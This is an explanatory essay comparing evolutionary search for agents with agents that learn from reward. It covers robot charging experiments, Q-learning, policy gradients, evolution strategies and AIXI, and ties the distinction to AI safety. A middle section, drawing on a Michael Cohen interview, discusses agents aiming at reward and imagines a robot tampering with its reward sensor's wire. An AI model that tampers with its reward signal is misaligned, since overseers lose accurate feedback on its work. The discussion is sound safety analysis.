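# Searching for agents and agents that learn: evolutionary algorithms, direct learning and why the difference matters for AI safety

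## Background: agents, scores and the two ways to get a high scorer

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a chess program or a robot vacuum cleaner. There are two ways to get an agent that scores well on a task. One is to search for it by trying out many candidate agents and keeping whichever does best. The other is to build a single agent that learns, meaning that it uses its own experience, including rewards, to change how it acts. Even if the resulting agents behave alike, people concerned with safety want to know which method produced them, because that may help predict how they will behave in situations that were not scored.

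### A robot that must find its charger

Suppose a small wheeled robot is in a room with a charging station in one corner. The environment is everything the robot's controller has to deal with, including the floor, the walls, the charger and even the robot's own battery. At each moment the controller receives an observation, which might consist of a few distance readings, the brightness of a lamp above the charger and the battery level. It responds with an action, which is a speed for each wheel. The policy is the rule that turns what the robot has observed into actions. For example, part of a policy could be "If the battery is low and the lamp is on the left, turn left."

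Reward is a number the agent receives after an action, or at the end of the task, and it should reflect how well things went. The designer of this robot might give it one point whenever it docks and nothing otherwise. An episode is one run of the task, from start to reset. The robot sets off with a full battery and drives around until its time or charge runs out, and then somebody puts it back.

Designers seldom write such a policy by hand. They usually give the robot a neural network, a web of simple units whose connections strengthen or weaken the signals that pass along them. Adjustable numbers called weights set the strength of each connection and so determine what the network computes. With different weights, the same sensor readings produce different wheel speeds, so finding a good policy means finding good weights.

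Michael Cohen, who works on the safety of such systems, describes the general problem, usually called reinforcement learning, in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. A program sends out actions, gets back observations and rewards, and has to work out how its actions affect future rewards. This differs from teaching a computer to recognise photographs of dogs, where someone supplies the right answer for every example, because a reward only indicates how good the program's actions were, not what it should have done instead.

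### Keeping the best robots

Suppose an experimenter builds a thousand of these robots and gives each one random weights. Most will spin on the spot or drive into a wall. Each robot runs for an episode or two and receives a single total score, its fitness. The experimenter replaces the worst eight hundred with altered copies of the rest, made by changing some weights at random (mutation) or combining the weights of two parents (crossover), and tests the new thousand. One round of varying, scoring and selecting is a generation, and a procedure that repeats it is an evolutionary algorithm. The population improves because selection removes the bad robots, so no robot has to improve during its own run. A robot that reaches the charger by luck can outscore one that steers towards it and just misses, so experimenters often average several runs before they select.

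Something similar has happened with real robots. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes a population of 100 two-wheeled robots in a dark arena, with a black charging patch in one corner and a small light tower behind it. Each robot's simulated battery ran flat after 50 cycles of sensing and moving. A trial lasted 150 cycles, so a robot had to recharge at least twice to keep going to the end. After 200 generations, the best robots moved widely around the arena, returned to the patch when about a tenth of their charge remained, and stayed only long enough to turn round.

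None of these robots learned where the charger was by changing its weights through experience, because each robot's genome fixed its weights for life. Yet the best networks contained an internal representation of the arena that combined the robot's location with its battery level, which let the robot time its return to the charger. The fitness score counted wheel speed and distance from the walls, but not charging. Charging helped only because a robot with a flat battery stops moving. Time on the charging patch itself earned very little, since the patch lay in a corner.

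Selection of this kind has to search among an enormous number of possible policies. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in the textbook section *Evolutionary Algorithms*, count the policies in two toy games. With six possible situations and four actions, there are 4,096 policies. With 250 situations, there are more policies than particles in the universe. No search can try more than a tiny fraction of that many. Selection finds good policies only because small changes to a decent policy often produce another decent policy, and occasionally a better one.

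### One robot that notices what worked

The alternative is to start with one robot and let it change. The robot acts, observes what follows, including any reward, and updates its weights or stored estimates accordingly. This cycle may repeat hundreds of times within an episode.

At first the robot docks only by accident. In one common method, docking raises the robot's estimate of how promising the spot just in front of the charger is. The next time the robot reaches that spot, its estimate for the previous spot rises a little too. Over many episodes the high estimates spread outward from the charger, until the robot can start almost anywhere and move to whichever neighbouring position has the highest estimate. Now and then it also has to try a move that looks worse, or it will settle on the first route it finds and never discover a shorter one.

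Robots have also learned to recharge in this way, though slowly. *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots* (2023) reports experiments in which robots learned to keep their energy close to a set level by using charging stations. When the stations recharged at different rates, a robot whose battery drained slowly began to collect more reward only around episode 10,000. It then spent more of its time near the weakest station, which supplied enough energy and was unlikely to push it above the set level too fast. Floreano and Keller's population went through about 20,000 robot lives in 200 generations, but the tasks and robots differ too much for these figures to show which method is faster.

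The contrast is clearer if someone moves the charger to the opposite corner but leaves the lamp where it was. A robot with fixed weights that always steered by the lamp will keep driving to the old corner until its battery dies, and any correction has to come from later generations. A robot that still updates will get less reward and may, after some wandering, learn the new route itself. Researchers have proposed more careful criteria for telling a search from a learner, such as whether feedback applies to single actions or only to whole lives.

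### One loop inside the other

The two methods can be combined, as they are in nature. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) describes animals as the product of two nested processes. Evolution, the outer loop, changes genomes over generations, and learning, the inner loop, changes an animal's brain during its life. More generally, an outer loop is any slow process that shapes an agent, and an inner loop is the faster learning within that agent.

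Zador thinks the outer loop, evolution, contributes more to animals' abilities than people tend to assume. A colt walks within hours and a spider can hunt from birth. Deer mice build the burrows typical of their own species even when raised by mothers of another species. But an animal can't inherit everything it needs to know. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it would still have to learn where the local groves are. A genome's capacity is also limited. Zador estimates that the human genome has about a millionth of the capacity needed to list every connection in a human brain. In large-brained animals, evolution passes on a set of rules for growing a brain, and much of the rest comes from experience.

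Neuroscientists use "learning" to mean a lasting change in behaviour that comes from an individual's experience, while engineers use it for any process that puts regularities from data into a network's weights. It is unclear what would count as the network's lifetime. Zador suggests that supervised learning, the standard way of training networks on labelled examples, could about as accurately be called "supervised evolution".

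Engineers have built nested loops on purpose. Elfwing and Doya (2014), in *Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies*, simulated robots that had to capture energy sources and find mates. Every robot learned both skills from scratch in a life of 288 seconds. It inherited five weights from its parents, which governed when it foraged and when it mated. It also inherited settings for its learning, including extra reward signals that made learning faster, so the outer loop helped shape the rewards used in the inner loop. There was no explicit fitness score. A robot left descendants by meeting another robot and exchanging genomes, and the more energy it had stored, the better its chances. In a nested system, "the score" can therefore mean either the reward an agent receives during its life or the success of that life as a whole.

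Tiwary, Young and colleagues (2025) applied the same scheme to eyes in *What if eye...?*. An evolutionary algorithm designed the eyes of simulated agents, and reinforcement learning taught each agent, again from scratch, to use them. Each agent's fitness was its performance after training. Agents that had to race through a maze ended up with seven small eyes spread around the body, while those that had to tell food from poison ended up with two large ones facing forward.

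Learning can steer evolution even when offspring do not inherit what was learned. *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law of Algorithmic Learning* illustrates this with a simplified version of a model by Hinton and Nowlan, which uses strings of 20 bits. Only one string, the target, succeeds. All others score equally badly, so a random string has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of success, and selection cannot favor one failing string over another. Suppose each individual can also alter its own bits at random during its life. Those that start close to the target are then more likely to hit it and leave more copies, although each copy carries the original string without the learned changes. Selection can therefore favor strings that are closer to the target, even if they do not match it at birth.

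Selection can also act on the ability to learn. *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning* (Kraaijeveld, Oostra and colleagues, 2018) reports on parasitic wasps that had to associate a colour with the presence of a host. Experimenters bred only from females that later chose the right colour. Within ten generations, the selected lines learned such associations better than before, and the improvement carried over to other cues and rewards.

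### Aiming at the score

A similar experiment on fruit flies failed to improve their learning. In *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory*, Hamlin, Baumann and colleagues (2025) trained flies to associate one of two odours with sugar, then put them at the bottom of a Y-shaped maze with an odour in each upper arm. Only flies that chose the sugar odour both straight after training and four hours later could breed. In the tenth generation, 52 per cent of the selected flies that made a choice in the first test chose correctly, the same share as in the fourth generation. But the selected flies had become more likely to climb. About 75 per cent of them left the starting chamber in that test, compared with 52 per cent of unselected flies. Flies had to climb to pass, so the test selected for climbing as well as learning, and far more of the variation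 in climbing was genetic.

Ten generations may have been too few. In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, Mery and Kawecki (2002) kept flies for 51 generations in conditions they expected to favour learning. Hamlin and colleagues cite that work as a case where learning did get faster and memories lasted longer. Still, anyone who looked only at the breeding rule would have guessed wrongly about what the maze flies had become good at.

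The same worry arises about machines, where it is a safety question. A system that scores well may be aiming at the score, or a selection process may have kept it only because it scored well. The host of the Hear This Idea interview illustrates the difference with dogs. A trainer who hands out treats gets a dog that wants treats, while a breeder who keeps the best performer from each litter may get dogs that perform just as well without knowing there was a contest.

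Cohen doubts that the breeder's picture will apply to very capable systems. An agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another has to work out what counts as success in each, and it can do so only by treating something it observes, such as the points on the screen, as evidence about its goal. Cohen thinks this already amounts to trying to maximise reward. The host offers humans as a counterexample, since evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet most people do not try to maximise how many they leave. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and has not finished, and that training algorithms will much more quickly remove policies that neglect reward.

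For the robot and its charger, the answer matters when the robot can get a high score without doing its task. Suppose the reward depends on a voltage reading and the robot finds that it can reach the sensor's wire. If the robot aims at the reward, it has a reason to tamper with the wire. It has no such reason if it merely has a habit of driving to lit corners that survived because it led to high reward, although this habit may still fail in other ways, such as by leading the robot down the stairs after a lamp.

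The distinction is hardest to apply to AIXI and neural networks. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that learns any computable environment and plans to maximize reward. It is a learner that no one had to select from many candidates. Neural networks, which underlie today's leading AI systems, get their weights from a process that resembles selection in some respects and learning in others, and they may go on learning after that process ends.

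## How to tell a search for agents from an agent that learns

A robot that drives to its charger looks the same whether an experimenter bred it or it found the route by itself. The difference lies in how it came to drive that way, and four questions help to bring it out:

- What changes? It may be the membership of a group of candidates, or the weights and estimates of a single agent.
- What information does the change use? It may be one total per candidate, or a record of what the agent observed, did and received along the way.
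- When does the change happen? It may come only after a whole run, or while the agent still has choices to make.
- Who receives the score? It may go to a procedure outside the agent, or to the agent that acts.

The breeding example with a thousand robots is a search for agents on every question, because the experimenter swaps robots in and out, looks at one total for each, waits until the run is over and tells the robots nothing. The lone robot that adjusts its estimates as it drives is an agent that learns, again on every question. Many systems are a search on some questions and a learning agent on others. How to classify them depends on which question matters most, and people who have tried to draw the line disagree about that.

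### Drawing the line by information or by timing

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, do not count evolutionary methods as true reinforcement learning. Their reason, as Barreto, Augusto and Barbosa report in *On the Characteristics of Sequential Decision Problems*, is that these methods cannot use valuable information that turns up during learning. An evolutionary algorithm runs a robot with a fixed policy and records only the total reward, not which parts of the room the robot crossed or which way it turned there. If the robot docks, its whole policy gets the credit, including what it would have done in corners it never entered.

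Poole and Mackworth make a similar criticism in *Evolutionary Algorithms*. If turning left in some situation is a mistake, the agent should ideally learn exactly that, but an evolutionary algorithm evaluates only the whole policy, after the run ends. The algorithm corrects the mistake very indirectly, as policies that turn left there eventually die out. Learning what to do in each situation separately also shrinks the problem. The smaller of their two toy games has 4,096 policies but only 24 situation-action pairs, and the number of pairs grows linearly with the number of situations, while the number of policies grows exponentially.

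In *Ontogenetic and Phylogenetic Reinforcement Learning*, Togelius, Schaul and colleagues (2009) turned this complaint into a definition. They borrowed two words from biology, where phylogeny is the history of a species and ontogeny is the development of an individual. A phylogenetic method updates a policy using only its fitness. An ontogenetic method can also use the states the agent visited and the rewards it got in each. The definition classifies methods only by the information they use, so an experimenter with one robot who changes its weights at random and keeps the change if the total reward goes up is using a phylogenetic method, even though there is no population and nothing breeds.

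Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) approaches the problem through a debate about which systems should be called "optimisers". It distinguishes selection from control. A selection process can build any candidate, find out how good it is, and try again. Early attempts don't affect how good later candidates are, and only the final output matters. Demski's standard example of control is a heat-seeking missile. It flies one path, and each correction changes which corrections remain possible. It has to steer by what its sensors detect on the way, because the full result is known only when it is too late to change course.

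Demski's contrast is mainly about timing and the consequences of a mistake. An experimenter who tests a hopeless robot loses an afternoon and then tests another. A robot that drives down the stairs while learning its way around a house has to continue with whatever damage it suffers, if it can continue at all. The contrast is also about where the feedback goes. In selection, it goes to the process that compares the candidates, whereas the missile gets its own feedback while it flies.

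A gambler facing a row of slot machines is harder to classify. The machines have different average payouts, which the gambler doesn't know. Demski calls this a control problem because the gambler keeps every win and loss, so each pull has to earn money as well as provide information. It resembles selection in that pulling one lever doesn't affect what any machine will pay later. If the casino allowed a free hour of practice and counted only the machine chosen at the end, the gambler would face a selection problem instead.

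Demski isn't satisfied with his own distinction between selection and control. The best version he can find is that selection is offline, meaning that only the end result counts, while control is online, meaning that each outcome counts as it comes. But natural selection, which is surely selection, has no end result and no practice period. One process can also contain the other. A chess program is a controller during a match, since every move matters, yet it picks each move by searching through a great many. Demski wonders whether the terms describe ways of analyzing a system rather than kinds of system. That idea is useful here because the same system can then be classified differently depending on how much of it we consider. A robot together with the program that updates its weights may be an agent that learns, while the robot without that program is only a fixed policy.

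### Two forks in a row

A task small enough to work out by hand shows why information matters. A robot comes to two forks, one after the other, and can tell which one it is at. It gets 1 point for turning left at the first fork and 1 point for turning right at the second. It gets nothing for the other turns, and the episode ends after the second fork.

Of the four policies, left-right earns 2 points, right-left earns 0, and left-left and right-right earn 1 each. Suppose an experimenter builds a left-left robot and a right-right robot and runs each once. Both score 1, so there is no basis for selecting one over the other. Each robot got half of the task right, but the experimenter can't tell that from the totals, let alone which half.

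Now suppose that a single robot drives both routes and uses value learning. It keeps an estimate of how much reward each turning at each fork will lead to, which makes four numbers, all zero at first. After each turn it applies the update rule of Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α · [r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the fork, a is the turning the robot took, Q(s, a) is its estimate for that turning, and r is the reward it just received. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate at the next fork, or zero if the episode is over. The bracket is the gap between what the robot now has reason to expect and what it expected before. The step size α, here 0.5, is the fraction of that gap the update closes. Many versions also shrink the future term by a discount factor, which isn't necessary with only two forks.

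On the left-left run, the robot turns left at the first fork and receives 1, so its estimate for that turn moves halfway from 0 to 1, to 0.5. It then turns left at the second fork and receives nothing, so that estimate stays at 0. On the right-right run, the robot turns right at the first fork and receives nothing. Both estimates at the second fork are still 0, so they add nothing, and the estimate for turning right at the first fork stays at 0. The robot then turns right at the second fork and receives 1, which raises the estimate for that turn to 0.5.

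At the first fork the robot now rates left at 0.5 and right at 0, and at the second it rates left at 0 and right at 0.5. If it follows its highest estimates, it will go left and then right, a route it has never taken, and collect 2 points. Driving the first two routes in the opposite order would have given slightly different estimates but the same policy. A third run, along the new route, raises the estimates for its two turns to 1 and 0.75, and further runs would bring them closer to their true values of 2 and 1.

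The experimenter can remedy this with crossover. She writes each policy as a string with one gene per fork, cuts both strings between the genes and swaps the ends, so left-left and right-right produce left-right and right-left. Crossover can create the best policy in one generation this way, but it also creates the worst one. The experimenter needs another round of tests to tell them apart, which brings the total to four runs, compared with two for the value learner.

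The difference grows with the number of forks. Suppose there are twenty, and the rewarded turn alternates between left and right. A robot that always turns left scores 10, and so does one that always turns right. If crossover cuts their strings at a single point, the offspring turn one way up to some fork and the other way after it, and score at most 11. Reaching a perfect score of 20 takes further rounds of crossover, mutation and selection. The value learner chooses correctly at all twenty forks after the same two runs.

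The example favours value learning, however, because every good turn is rewarded immediately. If there are two forks again and the robot gets the same points all at once at the end, neither turn at the first fork brings an immediate reward, and both lead to a second fork that looks the same to the robot. The update rule then moves the estimates for both first turns towards the same number, the best estimate at the second fork. However long the robot trains, these estimates give it no reliable way to learn which way to turn first. Comparing totals works as well as before, because left-right still scores 2.

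The robot could avoid this problem by remembering its first turn and treating "second fork, came from the left" as a separate situation. It could also credit each turn with the reward that actually followed instead of an estimate. Either way, the advantage of value learning depends on how well the robot's observations describe its situation.

### The case for judging whole policies

Moriarty, Schultz and Grefenstette (1999) argue in *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* that evolution does assign credit to individual decisions, but implicitly, because policies that contain bad decisions leave fewer offspring. They illustrate this with a grid of 25 squares, where an agent moves right or down and collects the payoff on each square. In a sample population of five policies, all five move right from one square, where moving right can lead to 15 more points and moving down to only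 8. The algorithm had no record of that square, but policies that moved down from it had scored worse.

Their best argument is an example with hidden states. An agent starts in a red or a green state with equal probability, and from there it can move to one of two other states, which both look blue. Turning right in either blue state earns 1 point. Turning left earns 3 points in one and loses 4 in the other. Q-learning keeps a single estimate for "blue, left", which averages −0.5, and another for "blue, right", which is 1. So the agent goes to blue from either start and turns right, for an average of 1 point.

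An agent that cannot tell the two blue states apart can still follow a better policy. From red, it enters the good blue state and turns left, for 3 points. From green, it avoids blue and takes an exit worth 0.75 points, which makes the average 1.875. When Moriarty and colleagues ran the two methods, Q-learning settled on the poorer policy in every run, while an evolutionary algorithm with a population of 50 policies consistently moved roughly 80 per cent of them to the better one. The evolved agents still could not tell the blue states apart, but they did well because selection had removed the policies that led to the bad one.

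This is a real advantage, but it comes from using totals, not from breeding. Any method that credits decisions with what actually followed has some of it. Some evolutionary systems also use what happens during a run. SAMUEL, which Moriarty and colleagues describe, evolves sets of rules such as "if the target is within this range, turn this much". When a run goes well, SAMUEL may narrow a rule to fit the sensor readings at which it fired, and pass the narrower rule on to offspring. Its crossover tries to keep together rules that fired one after another in a successful run. SAMUEL has a population, parents and offspring, but it isn't purely phylogenetic by the definition of Togelius and colleagues, because its changes draw on much more than fitness.

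Totals can also contain no information. Barreto and colleagues distinguish tasks in which the agent must avoid an error from tasks in which it must reach a goal. Balancing a pole on a moving cart is an error-avoiding task, and its failures are easy to rank, because a policy that keeps the pole up for ten seconds is better than one that manages five. Escaping a maze is a goal-reaching task, and every robot that fails to find the exit may get the same score. Selection then amounts to random search until a robot happens to find the exit, as in Hinton and Nowlan's model, where all strings but one were equally bad.

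A learner can do better in the maze if it loses a point for each step. It lowers its estimates for places it has already passed through without success, so it tends to try the others long before it finds the exit. If steps carry no penalty and only the exit earns a reward, its estimates stay at zero until it reaches the exit, and it has no more information than the search does. Barreto and colleagues think this helps to explain why published comparisons contradict each other. Several groups found that evolution did far better than reinforcement learning at balancing poles. But in an earlier experiment by Barreto and a co-author, reinforcement learning easily solved the Acrobot, a task in which a simulated gymnast has to swing its feet above a high bar, and evolution found no successful policy.

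Togelius and colleagues also got mixed results in a simple car-racing game. A value-learning method learned much faster than evolution, but it was less reliable and harder to tune, and evolution always reached a higher score in the end. They conjectured, with no systematic evidence either way, that value learning is unbeatable when there are few states and the agent can see which one it is in, and that phylogenetic methods generally win when states are continuous and partly hidden. *Synergies with Reinforcement Learning*, a more recent textbook chapter on the evolution of neural networks, describes reinforcement learning as more efficient when rewards arrive at every step, and evolution as poorly suited to tasks that require adaptation in real time.

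For someone judging a finished system, the information each method keeps matters more than its speed. Moriarty and colleagues point out that a table of estimates records what the agent learned about bad actions as well as good ones, while a population keeps only the policies that survived. If a situation rarely comes up, the gene that governs it has almost no effect on fitness, so mutations accumulate and the behaviour drifts towards randomness. A bred robot that rarely met a staircase may do anything at the top of one, even if its ancestors once had the right response. A learner with a separate estimate for each situation would still have its old estimate. This protection weakens when a neural network stores the estimates, because frequent updates for common situations can overwrite the estimates for rare ones.

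### Two gradients

Two other methods look less like breeding or a robot with a table of estimates. Both improve a single neural network by changing its weights in small steps along the gradient, the direction that raises the average score fastest. Nobody has a formula for how the room will respond to the robot, so both methods estimate the gradient from trial runs, but they use different information from each run.

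Evolution strategies, in the version that Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) used in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* to train fairly large networks, estimate the gradient as

(1/σ) · E[F(θ + σε) · ε]

The symbol θ stands for the network's weights. The training program makes many copies of the network and nudges each copy's weights by σε, where ε is a list of random numbers, one for each weight, and σ sets the size of the nudge. F is the total reward that a nudged copy earns in an episode, and E means the average over all the copies. The program multiplies each nudge by its copy's total reward, averages the results, and moves the original weights slightly in that direction.

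With a single weight, the formula reduces to a familiar measure of slope, the difference in score between two copies divided by the distance between them. Suppose σ is 0.1, a nudge of +0.1 leads to a score of 3, and a nudge of −0.1 leads to a score of 1. The values of ε are then +1 and −1, the average of score times ε is (3 − 1)/2 = 1, and dividing by σ gives 10. This equals the difference in score, 2, divided by the distance, 0.2. With thousands of weights, each copy tests a random combination of changes, and averaging over the copies shows which changes tended to go with high scores.

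Ordinary breeding keeps the best candidates, but an evolution strategy discards every copy, good or bad, and keeps only the original network, with its weights shifted. In terms of what changes, it therefore looks like an agent that learns, since the same network is adjusted throughout. In terms of information, it is as limited as ordinary breeding, because the program takes only one number from each episode.

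The policy gradient is

E[Σ ∇log π(a|s) · G]

In this case the agent chooses its actions with some randomness, and π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in situation s. ∇log π(a|s) is the change to the weights that would most increase the logarithm of that probability, and G is the resulting reward. The sum Σ runs over all the actions in an episode, and E is again an average, this time over episodes. Each action thus becomes more probable in proportion to the reward. Without the logarithm, actions the agent takes often would gain too much simply because they are increased more often.

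In *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000) proved a theorem that makes this practical. When an agent changes its policy, it also changes which situations it will get into, but the gradient needs no term for that effect. The agent can therefore estimate the gradient from its own runs without knowing how the environment works.

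The two forks show how close the two gradients can be. Suppose the robot starts out equally likely to turn left or right at each fork, and G is the total for the whole episode. If it drives left-left, the update pushes the odds at both forks towards left with a strength of 1. If it then drives right-right before the program applies any change, the update pushes the odds at both forks towards right with the same strength, and the two updates cancel. The same thing can happen with evolution strategies. Suppose the robot instead has one weight per fork, starting at zero, and turns left whenever the weight is positive. A nudge that makes both weights positive scores 1, and so does the opposite nudge, so their contributions cancel.

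From these two runs, the policy gradient learns no more than selection did, although the value learner had already solved the task. Part of the problem goes away if G counts only rewards that came after the action, as people normally do. The left-left run then doesn't change the policy at the second fork, because no reward followed that turn, while the right-right run still pushes the second fork towards right. The first fork remains tied, since each run collected 1 point from there on. To break that tie, the robot can use the immediate reward plus an estimate of the next fork's value. This combines a policy gradient with value learning, and Sutton and colleagues thought that a learned value function was essential for rapid learning.

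Given more runs, both gradients lead to the best route without such help. If the robot is equally likely to go left or right at each fork, a quarter of its runs will go left-right and score 2, and these runs affect the gradients more than the others. Averaged over all four routes, the policy gradient and the gradient from evolution strategies both point towards left at the first fork and right at the second. But two runs that each got half of the task right are not enough for either gradient to point this way.

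Salimans and colleagues describe policy gradients and evolution strategies as adding noise in different places. If a robot turns left or right depending on whether a weight is positive, its score jumps as the weight passes zero, and the jump gives training no useful slope to follow. Adding noise smooths out the jump. Policy gradients add noise to the actions, so the robot may choose differently at each fork, whereas evolution strategies add it to the weights, so each copy of the robot keeps the same altered behavior for a whole episode. This difference can change what training discovers. On a simulated walking task, evolution strategies found gaits, such as walking sideways or backwards, that the researchers never saw from the policy-gradient method they used for comparison.

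Where each method adds noise also affects how well it copes with long tasks. A policy-gradient estimate adds up one random term for every action, so its variance grows roughly in proportion to the length of the episode. If the robot makes a thousand turns and docks once, all thousand turns get some credit, though most had nothing to do with the docking. Evolution strategies add noise once per episode, however long it lasts. Discounting distant rewards or using a value function reduces the policy gradient's variance, but both may bias the estimate when actions have lasting effects. However, evolution strategies needed between three and ten times as much data to match a standard policy-gradient method on most of the Atari games that Salimans and colleagues tried.

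Each formula leaves out some information. Evolution strategies use only the network's weights and its total reward for each episode, not its internal structure or anything else that happens during the episode. The policy gradient uses the situations, the actions and the order of the rewards, but not which action caused which reward, and relies on averaging to separate their effects. Q-learning with one-step updates tracks each action closely but ignores how the agent got to where it is, which is why it went wrong in the blue states.

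### A network that learned and then stopped

*Synergies with Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that mixes evolution and reinforcement learning so thoroughly that a single label seems pointless. A population of networks evolves through selection on total reward. The program also stores every step these networks take and uses the steps to train a separate network by reinforcement learning. It periodically copies that network into the population, where it competes with the rest. The weights of a network that survives to the end may come from mutation, from detailed feedback on single actions, or from both. To answer the four questions here, one has to ask them about each part of the method.

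The same is true of a much more common case, in which engineers train the charger robot's network by policy gradient, then freeze the weights and ship the robot. The table lists the answers for this network before and after freezing, next to the simpler cases.

| System | What changes | Information used | When | Who receives the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bred robots | The group of robots | One total per robot | Between runs | The experimenter |
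| Evolution strategies | One network's weights | One total per nudged copy | Between episodes | The training program |
| Value learning on the job | One robot's estimates | Each action and what followed | After each action | The robot |
| Policy gradient, in training | One network's weights | Situations, actions and rewards | Often after whole episodes | The training program |
| The same network, frozen | No weights | None | Never | Nobody |

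Togelius and colleagues class policy gradient methods as ontogenetic, meaning that they count as learning, because the updates use the states the agent visited and the rewards that followed its actions. They treat this extra information as decisive, though they admit that the methods resemble phylogenetic ones in some ways. A policy gradient method represents the policy directly, usually without a value function, and because the actions are random, it implicitly tries out a range of policies.

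Demski would put the same robot closer to selection. He observes that reinforcement learning grew out of the idea of an agent that improves as it goes, but that people now very often use it offline to produce an effective agent, rather than using the learning algorithm itself as the agent. The engineers care about the final weights and not about how many times the robot crashed during training, much as a breeder cares about the last generation.

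The two verdicts are compatible because they describe different things. Togelius and colleagues classify the training method, and by that standard the network and the training program together were a system that learned. Demski's remark is about the purpose of the training and its product, and the customer receives only the network, without the training program. If somebody moves the charger but not the lamp, this robot will keep driving to the lamp, just as a bred robot with the same policy would.

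The question of who receives the score is the easiest to get wrong here. During the frozen robot's training, a formula used the reward to change the network's weights. The network never observed the reward unless the engineers also fed it in as an input. A value learner that updates on the job, however, has to take in each reward to work. Someone who hears that a robot "learned from reward" could easily assume that it observes a reward signal, which may be false for the frozen robot.

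An agent may still change its behavior when its weights are fixed. If its network has some memory of recent observations, it may adapt to the moved charger within a single run, which researchers call in-context learning. The last row of the table therefore describes only the network's weights, not everything the agent can do.

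## AIXI, an agent that learns without being selected

Unlike a robot with frozen weights, which may never observe a reward, AIXI receives a reward in every cycle and chooses each action to collect as much reward as it can over its lifetime. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000, originally under the name AIξ, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and published a book on it in 2005. AIXI combines decision theory with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction from the 1960s. Decision theory finds the best action for an agent that knows how likely each outcome is, and Solomonoff's theory supplies those probabilities when the agent starts out knowing nothing about its environment.

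Nobody can run AIXI because its formula requires unlimited computation, but it is useful as an exact description of what a learner without practical limits would do.

### The formula

AIXI lives for m cycles. In cycle k it outputs an action, aₖ, and receives an observation, oₖ, and a reward, rₖ. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the rule for choosing the action on one line:

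aₖ = arg max_aₖ Σ_oₖrₖ … max_aₘ Σ_oₘrₘ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum includes every program q that turns the actions a₁ … aₘ into exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ. The rest of the formula is easiest to read from right to left.

Each q is a possible environment, written as a program for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. One q might describe a room with a charger in the left corner, and another might describe a chess opponent. The sum includes only programs that correctly reproduce every observation and reward AIXI received before cycle k.

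A program q has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits. This is also the chance of producing q by flipping a fair coin for each bit. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler environments start with more weight. This is Hutter's version of Occam's razor, although the sum also includes every longer program that fits the history.

The bracket (rₖ + … + rₘ) is the total reward from now until the end of AIXI's life. The formula multiplies each possible total by the weight of the programs that would produce it, so a huge reward that only very long programs would produce adds little to the result.

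The max and Σ alternate because AIXI acts and receives input in turn. Each Σ averages over what AIXI might receive in a cycle, and each max picks the best action given what it has received by then. A chess program looks ahead similarly, considering its best move, then each possible reply, then its best move after that. The "arg max" at the front makes the formula return the best action rather than its value.

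Randomness needs no special treatment, since a room with an unreliable sensor is a mixture of rooms in which the sensor fails at particular moments. To compute AIXI's choice when looking 20 cycles ahead, however, a computer would have to compare over a trillion branches, even with only two actions and two possible responses per cycle, and each branch needs a sum over infinitely many programs. A computer can approximate AIXI's choice more and more closely, but in general it cannot determine when it has reached that choice.

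### One refuted program

Suppose AIXI controls the charger robot and only two programs still fit its history. The charger is in the left corner in the first program, which is 10 bits long, and in the right corner in the second, which is 12 bits long. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, a ratio of 4 to 1, so AIXI treats the left corner as 80 per cent likely. The robot has time for two trips, each to one corner, and gets 1 point each time it docks.

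If the robot goes left first, there is an 80 per cent chance that it docks, goes left again and earns 2 points. Otherwise it learns that the charger is on the right and earns 1 point on the second trip. The average is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. Going right first gives only 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so AIXI goes left. A robot that had to fix both trips in advance would do best by going left twice, for an average of 1.6. The extra 0.2 points come from choosing the second trip after seeing the result of the first, which is why the formula alternates max and Σ.

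The robot reaches the left corner and finds no charger. The 10-bit program predicted one, so it drops out and the 12-bit program now has all the weight. AIXI therefore sends the robot right. One observation reversed the decision, with no second robot and no new generation. The update also needed no step size, because AIXI cut the refuted program's weight straight to zero.

With the full set of programs, the change would be less absolute, because a longer version of a refuted theory can still fit the observations, though with less weight. For example, a 15-bit program might put the charger on the left but have it switched off during the first trip. This program would have an eighth of the weight of the 12-bit one, so if these were the only two left, AIXI would be eight-ninths sure of the right corner.

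Solomonoff's theory limits how long such mistakes can go on. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, derives a bound for an agent that only predicts a computable sequence. The agent's error at each step is 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct next symbol. Over all time, the squares of these errors add up to at most ½ · ln 2 · K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the sequence. For a 1,000-bit program, the limit is about 347, so large errors must eventually stop. An agent that acts has no equally strong guarantee, because its actions determine which evidence it gets.

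### What learns and what stays fixed

AIXI is a learner on all four questions that separate a search from a learner. The weights of the programs change inside a single agent. They change in every cycle while there are still choices to make, using the whole history in order. AIXI itself receives the reward as part of its input from the environment.

Hutter describes this learning as the elimination of programs that contradict the history. Despite its resemblance to selection, this process removes descriptions of the environment for making false predictions, not agents for getting little reward. A program that correctly predicts a lifetime of zero reward remains in the sum. AIXI also doesn't mutate the remaining programs to create new ones, because the sum included every possible program from the start.

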